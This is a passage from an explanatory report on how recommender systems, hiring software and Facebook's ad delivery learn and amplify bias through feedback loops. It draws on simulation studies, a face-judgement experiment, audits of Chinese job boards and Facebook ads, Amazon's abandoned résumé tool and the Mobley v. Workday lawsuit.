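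On the Amazon data, purchases generally became more concentrated on a few products as users relied more on recommendations. The researchers measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every product sells equally and approaches 1 when a few products account for nearly all sales. For one algorithm, it was 0.71 when users ignored recommendations and 0.95 when they always followed them. On the Last.fm data, the effect was small, and one algorithm increased the variety of what people played. Concentration grew more slowly over time on both datasets, so these loops did not run away as the urn did.

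Barlacchi and colleagues put more emphasis on another result, that each person's consumption became less varied over the months. But they found this at every level of reliance on recommendations, apparently including zero. The simulated users tended to return to things they had already bought or played, which could explain the decline even without a recommender. The comparison between users who follow recommendations and users who ignore them is better evidence of the loop's effect.

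*On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, 2026) simulated 50 rounds of retraining on four datasets. Each simulated user picked one of 30 recommended items at random, so any growing preference for popular items came from the algorithms. On data from the review site Epinions, random recommendations would have raised an average item's popularity by about one rating per round. The popularity of the items the algorithms recommended rose markedly faster. Effects on popularity differed widely between algorithms, even between some with similar accuracy.

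Both studies measured items rather than protected groups. Their results matter for such groups if, for example, women's music starts out less popular than men's, but neither study tested this. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a more relevant earlier simulation by Akpinar and colleagues of contact suggestions on networks like LinkedIn, in which men, the majority group, gained an increasing advantage.

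### When the bias stays bounded

Bias can stay bounded when a model is trained on its own output. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) studied what happens when some people tag their photos by hand, others let a model tag theirs, and developers then collect all the tagged photos to train the next model.

How much retraining widens a gap depends largely on what the model does when it is unsure. For example, if doctors and nurses look exactly alike in a set of photos, and people have tagged two-thirds of the photos "nurse", a model that always gives the most likely answer will tag every new photo "nurse". If there are as many new photos as old ones, the share tagged "nurse" rises from 67 to 83 percent. A model that instead tags a random two-thirds of the new photos "nurse" keeps the share at 67 percent, but it will be right only about 56 percent of the time instead of 67.

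Taori and Hashimoto call the condition for stability uniform faithfulness. A training method meets it if the average bias in a model's outputs stays within a small margin, δ, of the bias in its training data, whatever labels those data contain. Suppose that each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the model. The model's bias can then never differ from that of the original human labels by more than

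δ × (m + k) ÷ m

For example, if δ is 1 percentage point and the model labels 80 percent of new examples, the limit is 5 points. At that level, the training data are 4 points too high and the model adds 1 more. The next batch is 80 percent model labels, which are 5 points too high, and 20 percent human labels, which are not too high. Its average is therefore also 4 points too high, so the bias stops growing. If people stop supplying labels, the bias grows without limit.

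The researchers tested this by repeatedly retraining image models. In one test, half the images showed dogs and the model labelled 80 percent of each new batch. After about 90 rounds, the share of images the model classified as dogs had risen by only 0.8 points. Gender labels were much less stable. In photos of activities where women were over-represented, such as cooking, 70 percent of the original labels were female. The first model predicted "female" 90 percent of the time, and the figure rose to 97 percent after 16 rounds. The formula sets no useful limit in this case, because it multiplies the initial error of 20 points by five, which allows any result.

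The guarantee limits only the bias that the loop adds, so the bias in the original labels remains. The proof also requires that δ does not increase as the dataset grows, that the mix of photos stays the same whatever the model does, and that the model's answers do not change how people label photos. A recommender with selective labels breaks the second requirement, because its outputs determine which cases enter the data.

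### People who learn from a biased system

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) gives reason to doubt that last assumption. The researchers showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53 percent of the time. The researchers then trained an image model on these answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65 percent of new sets.

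The model exaggerated the bias because people's answers were so inconsistent. When the researchers gave it correct labels, with just enough switched to make 53 percent "more sad", its outputs had the same 3-point bias as the labels. When they gave it random labels, 53 percent of which were "more sad", it always chose that more common answer because the faces didn't help it predict the label. This is the same problem as with the indistinguishable nurses and doctors.

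Next, 50 new people judged the faces, saw the biased model's answer and could then change their own. Before they had seen any of the model's answers, they chose "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time. Once the model was introduced, the first answers they gave, before seeing its answer for each set, became steadily more biased, from 50.7 percent "more sad" in the first block of trials to 61.4 percent in the last. They were learning the model's general bias as well as copying particular answers.

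When participants instead saw answers from people who had learned from the first group, their bias did not change significantly. Participants reached only 55.3 percent when the researchers presented the model's answers as another person's, and 54.6 percent when they presented people's answers as the model's. People were therefore responding both to the model's stronger bias and to the belief that the answers came from an AI.

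Judging faces as sad or happy has little to do with protected groups, but another experiment tested bias about race and sex using images from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When asked for photos of a financial manager, it produced white men 85 percent of the time. Participants chose who was most likely to be a financial manager from six people of different races and sexes. They picked a white man in 32.4 percent of trials before seeing the generated images and 38.2 percent afterwards. A comparison group that saw abstract patterns showed no significant change.

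The influence can also be beneficial. In a task where people estimated the movement of dots, an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. Glickman and Sharot don't know how long any of these effects last. They also did not train a new model on the more biased people's answers, so the experiments cover only one pass from people to a model and back to people. Repeated passes could plausibly increase the bias further, but they did not measure this.

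### Evidence from live services

The evidence that bias grows over many rounds of retraining comes almost entirely from simulations. Researchers usually started with real ratings, purchases or photos, then used formulas to generate everything afterwards. Mansoury and colleagues write that a test on a real platform would have been ideal, but they had no access to one. Glickman and Sharot observed real people, but in online experiments rather than in a service that was learning from them.

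Stoecker and colleagues screened 347 papers and found 24 that tested a remedy for bias over repeated rounds, either in a simulation or in a live service. More than half measured only performance, such as click rates, and did not measure bias. This was especially common in live tests.

*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021), an example from Facebook, presents a mathematical model in which users come to like what they see more of and the recommender adapts in turn. The researchers proved that, under mild conditions, preferences in this model keep getting stronger and never settle. They then tested a remedy on a large live video recommender by showing people less potentially objectionable content, and engagement rose by up to 2 percent. This suggests that a platform can interrupt such a loop without losing its users' interest. But the trial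 did not test whether preferences had been growing stronger beforehand, and it concerned types of content, not differences between protected groups.

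## Hiring tools and job platforms

Hiring has produced some of the best-known cases of machine bias, but outsiders know much more about how the systems learned in some cases than in others. Amazon trained its abandoned résumé tool on old records. Four Chinese job boards seem to adjust their recommendations to what recruiters and applicants do, but most of the gender gap researchers found there existed before either group had done anything. The plaintiffs suing Workday, which sells recruiting software, allege that the software learns employers' prejudices, but no court has yet decided whether it does.

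### Amazon's résumé tool

In 2014, Amazon began building software to pick out the best job candidates from their résumés. Dastin's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), a Reuters report based on accounts from five people familiar with the project, describes a system that gave candidates one to five stars. A team in Edinburgh created 500 models, each for a particular job type and location, and taught them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. Amazon trained the models on résumés it had received over ten years, mostly from men.

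By 2015, Amazon had realised that the system rated men and women differently for software and other technical jobs. It lowered the scores of graduates of two women's colleges and of applicants whose résumés included the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It gave little weight to skills that most applicants shared, such as the ability to program, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

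Dastin does not report which outcome the models learned to predict, so the exact cause of the penalty is uncertain. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman argues that a tool that looks for résumés like those in its training data will almost certainly reproduce the existing workforce. If Amazon's tool worked this way, a phrase that few men use would have lowered a candidate's score even if recruiters had treated every woman fairly. If the models instead learned which past applicants Amazon had hired, any prejudice in those decisions would also have affected the scores.

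Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral towards the terms it had found, but Dastin's sources said this did not guarantee that the models wouldn't find other ways to sort candidates that could prove discriminatory. An engineer might, for example, think to neutralise "women's" but miss a verb like "executed", which looks like an ordinary word about work.

Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the tool recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with results that were close to random. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the rankings but never relied on them alone.

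Amazon's tool learned from old records, not from live behaviour, though writers often cite it as if it had picked up bias from its users. A feedback loop could have formed if Amazon had retrained the models on the people its recruiters hired after seeing the star ratings, but nothing in Dastin's account suggests that Amazon did this. The case is good evidence that old hiring data can contain proxies for sex, and that removing a few of them may not be enough to prevent bias.

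### How recruiters can train a candidate ranking

Other companies sell employers rankings of candidates. LinkedIn was offering algorithmic rankings by 2018, as Dastin noted. A ranking system can start by comparing the text of a résumé with that of a job posting, and then learn from what recruiters do with the candidates it shows them. Opening a profile, sending a message, inviting someone to an interview and rejecting an application can become training labels.

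A hire is a more considered label than a click, but hires are rare and may come months later. Clicks are plentiful, but recruiters often click after seeing only a summary card with a few facts about the candidate. If Agan and colleagues are right about quick choices, these clicks should reflect more prejudice than decisions made after an interview.

Rejections are especially hard to interpret because many rejected applicants were never considered. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and are equally suitable. The ranking puts 35 men and 15 women in the top 50. A recruiter reads only those 50 résumés, messages one in five of each group, fills the job and closes the posting. The software then marks everyone else as rejected.

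| | Applied | Read by the recruiter | Messaged | Messaged, as a share of applicants | Messaged, as a share of those read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 35 | 7 | 7% | 20% |
| Women | 100 | 15 | 3 | 3% | 20% |

A model trained on all 200 outcomes will learn that men are more than twice as likely to succeed, although this recruiter treated men and women identically. Training only on the résumés that the recruiter read would avoid this error, but the service must have recorded which ones were read. Those résumés would still provide no information about the other 150 applicants. Exploration could supply some of the missing outcomes, and Li, Raymond and Bergman have applied it to résumé screening.

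CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims* reports that job seekers increasingly use AI to tailor their résumés to the AI that screens them. A ranking system that keeps learning may therefore learn partly from résumés that applicants tailored to an earlier version of it.

beSpacific's *Auditing for Bias in Resume Search Engines* describes a study by Le Chen, Ruijun Ma, Anikó Hannák and Christo Wilson, who collected search results covering 855,000 candidates on Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder and tested them for gender inequalities. An outside audit like this can detect a gap in the rankings, but a single set of search results can't show whether the gap comes from recruiters' past clicks, the wording of résumés or a fixed rule.

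### How applicants' habits can train a job recommender

Job boards also learn from job seekers. Zhang and Kuhn (2025) describe two common methods in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*. The simpler one recommends jobs similar to those a person has already applied for. The other, item-based collaborative filtering, finds people who applied for the same job and recommends the other jobs they applied for. It needs no résumé information.

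Both methods can recommend jobs to an individual based on a group's average habits. Zhang and Kuhn review research that found, for example, that women are more willing than men to give up pay for flexible working arrangements. Suppose a woman wants to become a manager and cares little about hours. She applies for an office job with regular hours, and most of the earlier applicants were women who then applied for assistant posts. Collaborative filtering will show her assistant posts too, even if no recruiter is prejudiced.

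Applications also depend on which jobs people are shown. Suppose men and women each apply for one in ten of the jobs they see, whatever the type. A board shows each woman 60 assistant posts and 40 management posts, and shows each man the reverse. Each woman will then send six applications for assistant posts and four for management posts, and each man will send four and six. In the log, men and women will appear to prefer different jobs, although they differed only in what the board showed them. Zhang and Kuhn warn that recommenders can make men and women seem to choose stereotypical jobs in this way. If the board is retrained on this log, the effects of its past recommendations will be counted as applicants' preferences.

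### An audit of four Chinese job boards

Zhang and Kuhn tested China's four largest job boards, which together have more than 100 million active job seekers a month. They created 2,240 fictitious profiles in pairs. The profiles in each pair had the same education, experience, current job and desired job, and differed only in declared gender and a first name to match it. The pairs covered 35 types of job on each board, four cities and two age groups. All four boards required users to state their gender, and Chinese law permits recommendation algorithms to use it.

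This design gives a cleaner comparison than earlier outside audits of job advertisements on social networks, where researchers had less control over the qualifications of the people who saw each advertisement. It also let Zhang and Kuhn see how the recommendations changed as they fed the boards new behaviour.

Both profiles in a pair went live at the same time, and the researchers immediately recorded the jobs recommended to each. They then left the profiles inactive for two weeks, while recruiters could find and view them. After that, they used each profile to apply for its top ten recommended jobs, and did so twice more, two weeks apart. Between July 2020 and April 2021, the researchers collected 177,320 recommendations.

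Men and women mostly saw the same jobs. Both members of a pair received 87.6% of the recommendations. The table shows how the jobs differed, first among those that only one member saw and then across all recommendations.

| Jobs recommended to men, compared with women | Among jobs that only one of the pair saw | Across all recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised pay | 1.5% higher | 0.2% higher |
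| Experience requested | 7.2% more | 0.9% more |
| Chance that the employer has at least 1,000 staff | 2.7 percentage points higher | 0.3 percentage points higher |
| Stereotypically female wording | 0.58 standard deviations less | 0.07 standard deviations less |
| Stereotypically male wording | 0.13 standard deviations more | 0.02 standard deviations more |

The researchers scored the 172 most common words and phrases in the advertisements for how male or female each seemed, using published word lists, two surveys and ChatGPT. Jobs shown only to women were more likely to ask for patience and carefulness, to mention administrative tasks and regular hours, and to refer to an applicant's face or figure. Jobs shown only to men more often mentioned leadership, night work and the ability to work under pressure.

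The gaps are small, but they reflect only the effect of changing the gender on an otherwise identical profile. Both members of a pair worked in the same occupation and wanted to stay in it, so the boards had little opportunity to steer women out of fields such as engineering. Real men and women also differ in their past jobs and the words they use to describe them, differences the audit deliberately removed. The total gap between the jobs they see could therefore be much larger.

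### Did recruiters' behaviour change the recommendations?

Most of the gap was present in the first recommendations, before any recruiter had seen the profiles and before they had been used to apply for any job. The initial difference in stereotypically female wording was 95 percent as large as the difference over the whole experiment, and the initial gaps in experience and employer size were at least as large as the overall ones. The initial pay gap was smaller and not statistically significant. Since the profiles in each pair were otherwise identical, Zhang and Kuhn conclude that the boards must have used declared gender when matching people to jobs.

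Zhang and Kuhn's audit shows that a new profile's own history added little to the gap, but it does not rule out that the boards had learned their bias from users. A board might have trained its matching model on years of other people's applications and recruiters' responses, and Zhang and Kuhn count any effect of such training as part of the initial match.

The two weeks when the profiles were inactive are the best test of whether recruiters' behaviour affects recommendations. Over those weeks, the share of top-ten recommendations that differed within a pair rose from 9.7 to 12.2 percent, the largest jump in the experiment. Pairs that recruiters viewed more often also had less similar recommendations afterwards. Each extra view was associated with about one more single-gender job per 1,000 recommendations.

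Male and female profiles can be shown different jobs without those jobs being more stereotypical, so Zhang and Kuhn also checked the jobs' content. Over the same two weeks, the gap in stereotypically female wording grew from just over 0.04 to about 0.07 standard deviations, an increase that narrowly missed statistical significance. None of the other gaps grew. The wording gap was larger in pairs with more profile views, and this relationship came entirely from views of the female profiles. One plausible explanation is that recruiters filling jobs with stereotypically female features clicked on women's profiles more often, and the boards responded by showing those women similar jobs.

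Zhang and Kuhn call the evidence suggestive, which seems right because they did not control which profiles recruiters viewed. When employers have many vacancies, they may view more profiles, and the boards also have more jobs to spread between the members of a pair. Views and differences could therefore rise together without one causing the other. The number of available jobs did not explain the whole relationship when the researchers adjusted for it, but only an experiment that assigned views at random would rule out other common causes.

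The evidence that the profiles' own applications affected the recommendations is weaker. By the end, 17.6 percent of recommendations differed between the two profiles in a pair, and the gap in stereotypically female wording had passed 0.10 standard deviations. We would expect this if the boards learned from the applications, because the profiles always applied for the jobs the boards ranked highest. But recruiters were viewing the profiles throughout, which could also explain the differences.

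To separate the two influences, Zhang and Kuhn compared recommendations just before and just after each batch of applications. These were only seconds apart, so recruiters had no time to respond. The lists became less alike, but none of the measured job characteristics shifted significantly towards a stereotype. With so few observations, the test could have missed a small effect. Real applicants might also behave differently from these profiles. The board could stop making stereotypical suggestions to a woman who ignores them and make more to one who follows them.

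Zhang and Kuhn suggest that removing gender from the boards' inputs would probably narrow the gaps. They also ask whether all of the gap is undesirable. The profiles did not state preferences about hours or travel, so the boards were in effect inferring them from gender. That helps women whose preferences are typical and makes suitable jobs harder to find for everyone else. Asking applicants directly about hours and travel would serve both groups better, because the boards would have less need to infer their preferences.

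### The lawsuit against Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is a US lawsuit over whether a company that sells hiring software can be liable for discrimination in its customers' hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's tools and was rejected every time. Some rejections allegedly came within hours, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), citing Reuters. The plaintiffs also argue that Mobley's degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, could have served as a proxy for race.

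The case rests on disparate impact, a legal theory that covers practices which appear neutral but harm one protected group more than others. The plaintiffs must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and prove that it caused the disparity, but they do not have to prove that Workday meant to discriminate. In 2024, the court dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims continue, as Labor and Employment Law Insights reported. The court rejected the argument that Workday was an "employment agency" but accepted that the company could be an "agent" of its customers, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).

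In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary approval for people aged 40 and over to join the age claim against Workday as a group. In June 2026, she ruled that California's anti-discrimination law could apply to applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also let a claim proceed that the software uses proxies for disability, such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not added it properly.

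These rulings decided which claims could go forward, not whether the software discriminates. In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify the wider case as a class action. On November 10, Workday opposed that request and asked Judge Lin to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people had joined. She will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

### What the plaintiffs say the software learned

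The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) summarises the complaint's two accounts of how Workday's tools learned. In the first, the Workday Assessment Connector feature detects that an employer disfavours candidates from a protected group and then recommends such candidates less often, which would be bias learned from live behaviour. In the second, the algorithms train only on a company's current employees, so they favour applicants who resemble those employees. That could be bias learned once from old records, as at Amazon, unless Workday or its customers keep retraining the algorithms on new hires.

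Workday disputes both accounts. It told the court at a hearing that the Assessment Connector only links to other companies' AI tools, but offered no evidence for this at the time. It told Fortune (2025) that its AI compares the qualifications in an application with those the employer asked for, and isn't trained to use or identify race, age or disability. This answers the accusation that the AI uses those traits directly, but it doesn't rule out proxies, since a model can penalise a gap in employment without any information about illness.

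In its November brief, Workday names three challenged features, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters to consider again. The Assessment Connector is not among them. Workday says that two different companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on.

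Workday also argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined the age claim. It says the plaintiffs' own statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. This makes the rejections weaker evidence of a biased algorithm, but it does not rule out bias. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers made about 27 million offers through Workday in 2024 from 356 million applications, or about one for every 13. At that rate, rejections would be common with or without the AI features, even if those features reduced older applicants' chances.

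A better test would compare the success rates of older and younger applicants with similar qualifications, at employers that used the features and employers that did not. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained does not include it. The District Court had suggested in 2025 that graduation dates could help identify older applicants. Testing for age discrimination may require such proxies, even though they can also let a model discriminate.

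### What remains unproved

Workday's lawyers say recruiters and hiring managers, not the software, decide whom to reject. The District Court's 2025 order recognises a version of this defence. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and refused to interview the oldest, the company that made the spreadsheet would not be liable. Workday might be liable, because its software allegedly helps decide who moves forward.

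Software that learns from an employer's choices would fall between these cases. The employer would have supplied the prejudice without giving an instruction, and the software would have used it in recommendations about new people. The court did not decide how much of any disparity comes from employers' preferences and how much from Workday's own algorithms.

No public finding establishes that any of the three features changes in response to recruiters' decisions. Workday says Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from the posting and the application and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A tool could do this for years without an update. It might still disadvantage older applicants, for example by failing to recognise older names for the same skill, but it would not have learned that bias from users. To show that a tool had learned bias from users, the plaintiffs would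 need records of how employers' decisions entered later training, and evidence that the affected group's scores then fell.

The plaintiffs may never have to show that Workday's tools learned from recruiters, because a disparate impact claim requires proof that a practice caused a disparity, not an explanation of how the software came to work that way. They could also lose because they can't identify who received a score. In either case, the lawsuit might not establish how the software learns.

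## How click prediction steers job and housing advertisements

Outsiders cannot easily test hiring software such as Workday's, but anyone can buy an advertisement on Facebook and get a report on who saw it. Researchers have used these reports to show that Facebook shows different job and housing advertisements to different groups, even when the advertiser asks to reach everyone. The main cause seems to be the platform's prediction of who will respond, though it also matters that some people cost more to reach than others.

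### The advertising auction

Meta, which owns Facebook, sells advertising in two stages. In the first, targeting, the advertiser chooses an audience. In the second, delivery, Meta runs an auction each time someone in that audience is about to reach an advertising slot. The results determine which members of the audience see the advertisement.

The winner is the advertisement with the highest total value. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula as

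total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click or buy. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) explains that machine-learning models estimate it from people's past behaviour, including which advertisements they clicked and which apps they installed. The quality score also depends partly on users' responses, such as how often they hide the advertisement. Advertisers generally set a budget and leave Meta to choose each bid.

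Suppose a garage wants to hire a mechanic and targets an advertisement at both Ben and Anna, bidding $2 per click for each. The model predicts a 3 percent chance that Ben will click and a 2 percent chance that Anna will. The best rival advertisement has a total value of 0.06 for each of them.

| User | Bid | Predicted click rate | Quality score | Total value | Best rival | Who sees the garage's advertisement |
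|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | $2 | 3% | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.06 | Ben does |
| Anna | $2 | 2% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 | Anna does not |

A difference of one percentage point in the predicted chance of a click determined which of them was shown the job ad. The garage would have to bid more than $2.50 to reach Anna. If the model underestimated her chance of clicking, selective labels will hide the mistake, because she can't click on an ad she isn't shown.

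This can happen even when the prediction is accurate. Meta acknowledges that its models might underestimate a group's interest, but also that an accurate model could repeat an existing disadvantage. Its example is that women have fewer role models in physics and may therefore show less interest in physics careers. Platforms also have a commercial reason to leave such differences alone. *Into the Unknown* (2026) points out that if groups respond at different rates, showing an advertisement to them equally makes the system perform worse, even with perfect predictions. It lists these different response rates as one of three main causes of uneven delivery, alongside predicted relevance and competition between advertisers.

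### Running advertisements in pairs

An uneven audience is hard to interpret by itself. An advertisement may reach mostly men because more men were online that day, or because other companies were bidding heavily for women. To rule out such causes, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, ran advertisements with the same target audience, budget and start time, and changed only the content and the page each one linked to. The advertisements faced the same users and rival bidders, so a difference between the audiences they reached, which the team calls skew, had to come from how Facebook treated the content.

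Facebook reports the sex of the people an advertisement reaches but not their race. To estimate race, the researchers used North Carolina voter records to upload lists of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others, then checked where each advertisement had appeared. About a tenth of the deliveries fell outside these areas, so the researchers could not classify them.

The researchers advertised 11 kinds of job for 24 hours, with five photographs for each. Advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 percent male and 72 percent white. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85 percent female, and the audience for taxi jobs was 75 percent Black. The audience for janitor jobs was more than 65 percent female and more than 75 percent Black.

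In the housing results, the audience was 73 percent Black for luxury rentals and 51 percent Black for cheap houses for sale. An unrelated advertisement that linked to Google reached about the same mix as the luxury rentals, so the 73 percent figure does not show that Facebook was steering luxury rentals towards Black users. The cheap houses were the unusual case, because they reached far more white people than the Google advertisement did. The researchers had uploaded equal numbers of Black and white voters but did not know how many of each used Facebook, so only comparisons between advertisements are informative.

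The same process can be harmless. An advertisement for a list of country albums reached an audience that was 80 percent white, while one for hip-hop albums reached an audience that was 13 percent white. Jobs and housing are different because the law protects access to them and because people don't know which advertisements they aren't shown. Ali and colleagues note that someone curious about advertisements aimed at another group can read that group's newspaper, but has no easy way to see such advertisements on Facebook.

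### Skew before the first click

Ali and colleagues found that Facebook showed advertisements to audiences skewed by gender from the start, rather than showing each one to everyone and then following the early clicks. An advertisement about bodybuilding reached an audience that was over 75 percent male, and one about cosmetics reached an audience that was over 90 percent female. When the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the proportions reversed within an hour, although men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly.

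A further test used pictures that were 98 percent transparent, so users saw a blank white square but software could still read the image. When the team targeted all adult users in the United States, the audience was about 60 percent male for the hidden "male" pictures and about 45 percent male for the hidden "female" ones, much the same as for the visible versions. Since users couldn't have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, Facebook's software must have classified the images and predicted who would be interested.

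Similarly, Zhang and Kuhn's audit of Chinese job boards found that most of the gap between men and women was present in the first recommendations. In both cases the system treated men and women differently before anyone had responded to the new material. Meta's description of its models suggests that, on Facebook, this difference came from how people had responded to other advertisements. If so, Facebook's system learned the bias from the live behaviour of earlier users. Ali and colleagues could not test whether retraining made the skew grow, because they could not see the training data and their job advertisements ran for only a day.

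### Equal qualifications, different workforces

Facebook could reply that more men than women are qualified to be lumberjacks. American employment law allows advertisers to prefer people with qualifications that a job genuinely requires. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann expected platforms to use this defence, so they paired ads for similar jobs at two employers, one with many more women in its workforce or industry than the other. They ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn, with a different audience each time.

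| Job | Employer linked with more men | Employer linked with more women | Trials with significant skew, Facebook | Trials with significant skew, LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers are men) | Instacart (over half of drivers are women) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff are women) | Netflix (35% of technical staff are women) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
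| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (women hold 17.9% of such jobs at car dealers) | Reeds Jewelers (women hold 62% of such jobs at jewellers) | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The reasoning works as follows. Suppose women make up 40 percent of the people in the audience who are online and qualified to deliver food. If Facebook delivered both driver advertisements purely on the basis of qualifications, women would make up about 40 percent of the viewers of each. An outside auditor doesn't know the true figure, but doesn't need it, because it is the same for both. The test is simply whether

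share of women among viewers of advertisement 1 = share of women among viewers of advertisement 2

In every trial on Facebook, women made up a larger share of the audience for the advertisement from the employer with more women. A shortage of qualified women cannot explain this, because it would have affected both advertisements.

The design depends on the jobs being similar. This is plausible for delivering pizza and delivering groceries, but less so for selling cars and selling jewellery, or for engineering jobs at two very different companies. Some of the workforce figures are also rough. The one for Domino's comes from a British pay report, while the advertisements ran in North Carolina. But an error in these figures would not create a false difference in delivery.

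The audit does not rule out that men and women are interested in different jobs. Women on Facebook may be more likely to click on an ad for a job with Instacart than one with Domino's, perhaps because they already know women who do that job, and the model may have predicted this correctly. Imana and colleagues argue that such a prediction would still reproduce the gender imbalance in the workforce, which the requirements of the job do not justify.

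Imana and colleagues did not find skew on LinkedIn, though their result is often summarised as showing that there was none. They say the one significant trial barely passed the threshold and went in the opposite direction from the one they expected. Even on a platform with no skew, nine such tests would produce at least one false alarm about 37 percent of the time. But the LinkedIn samples were small. The platform does not report viewers' sex, so the team inferred it from location, and in one set of trials they could not do so for roughly a third to two-fifths of the showings. In a driver trial from that set, women made up 49 percent of the identifiable showings for Domino's and 54 percent for Instacart. With about 900 showings between them, the gap could easily be chance, but it could also be a small skew that the audit could not confirm.

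### What the advertiser asked for

Advertisers also tell the platform what they want to achieve. In the trials above, the researchers chose "conversion", a setting under which Facebook looks for people likely to act, for example by applying. Facebook could therefore argue that it only did what the advertiser asked.

Imana and colleagues repeated the Facebook trials with "reach", which asks for as many viewers as possible. The gaps shrank, but seven of the nine trials still showed significant skew. Asking for applicants probably makes delivery more uneven, but employers can't avoid the problem by asking only for a large audience.

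This matters for deciding who is responsible. Section 230, a US law, broadly protects platforms from liability for what others publish on them. Platforms can claim that protection more easily if the advertiser's choices caused the skew than if the skew persists whatever the advertiser chooses. Imana and colleagues took no position on how a court should decide, and it was unclear whether Title VII, the main employment discrimination law, covered advertising platforms.

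### When women cost more to reach

Delivery can also be uneven when predicted clicks are equal. Suppose the model in the earlier example gives Anna and Ben the same 3 percent chance of clicking, so that the garage's advertisement has a total value of 0.07 for each. A cosmetics company then starts bidding only for women, which raises the highest competing value for Anna's slot to 0.08. The garage still wins Ben's slot but loses Anna's. Baumann calls this a competitive spillover, because one company's decision to target women changes who sees another company's advertisement.

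Lambrecht and Tucker's *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019) reports a field test of an advertisement for careers in science and technology. The advertisement was meant to be gender-neutral, but fewer women than men saw it. Lambrecht and Tucker attribute this to advertisers paying more to reach younger women, which leads a system that looks for cheap views to find more of them among men. Low predicted interest is a poor explanation here, because the women who saw the advertisement clicked on it more often than the men did, as Ali and colleagues point out.

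Ali and colleagues tested the idea by running the same advertisement with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was more than 55 percent male at very low budgets and less than 45 percent male at high ones. This is what we would expect if advertisers with small budgets tend to lose the more expensive auctions to reach women.

Price can therefore explain why a neutral advertisement leans towards men, and why the lean depends on how much the advertiser spends. It cannot explain the main results of the paired audits. The lumber and supermarket advertisements had the same budget and competed for the same people at the same time, so high prices for women would have pushed both audiences towards men. But the lumber audience was 90 percent male and the supermarket audience 85 percent female. The same reasoning applies to Domino's and Instacart, and to the hidden pictures. Prices probably affected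 all of these audiences, but something else caused the differences between them.

The remedy also depends on whether predictions or prices cause the skew. If predictions do, Meta could change its models or the data they learn from. But even a perfectly unbiased click model would not remove skew caused by price, and someone would have to pay more to reach women.

### From targeting rules to delivery

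The first reforms dealt with targeting. After a 2019 settlement with civil rights organisations, Meta stopped American advertisers from choosing the sex or age of the audience for housing, job and credit advertisements, and later extended the restrictions to Canada and the European Union. These rules stop an employer from deliberately excluding women but leave the auction unchanged. Ali and colleagues warn that the rules may increase the auction's influence, since a broader audience gives the system more people to choose from. In their tests, both the budget effect and the effect of the hidden pictures were stronger when they targeted the whole country than when they used smaller uploaded lists.

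Meta also said in 2023 that it was removing protected traits, and features whose names suggested them, from the models that deliver these advertisements to people in the United States and Canada. As the electrician example showed, proxies could preserve much of a gap after such a change. Meta's Variance Reduction System, which followed a settlement with the US Justice Department, adjusts delivery itself. However, Meta announced it only for the United States, in *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023).

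### The Dutch and French decisions

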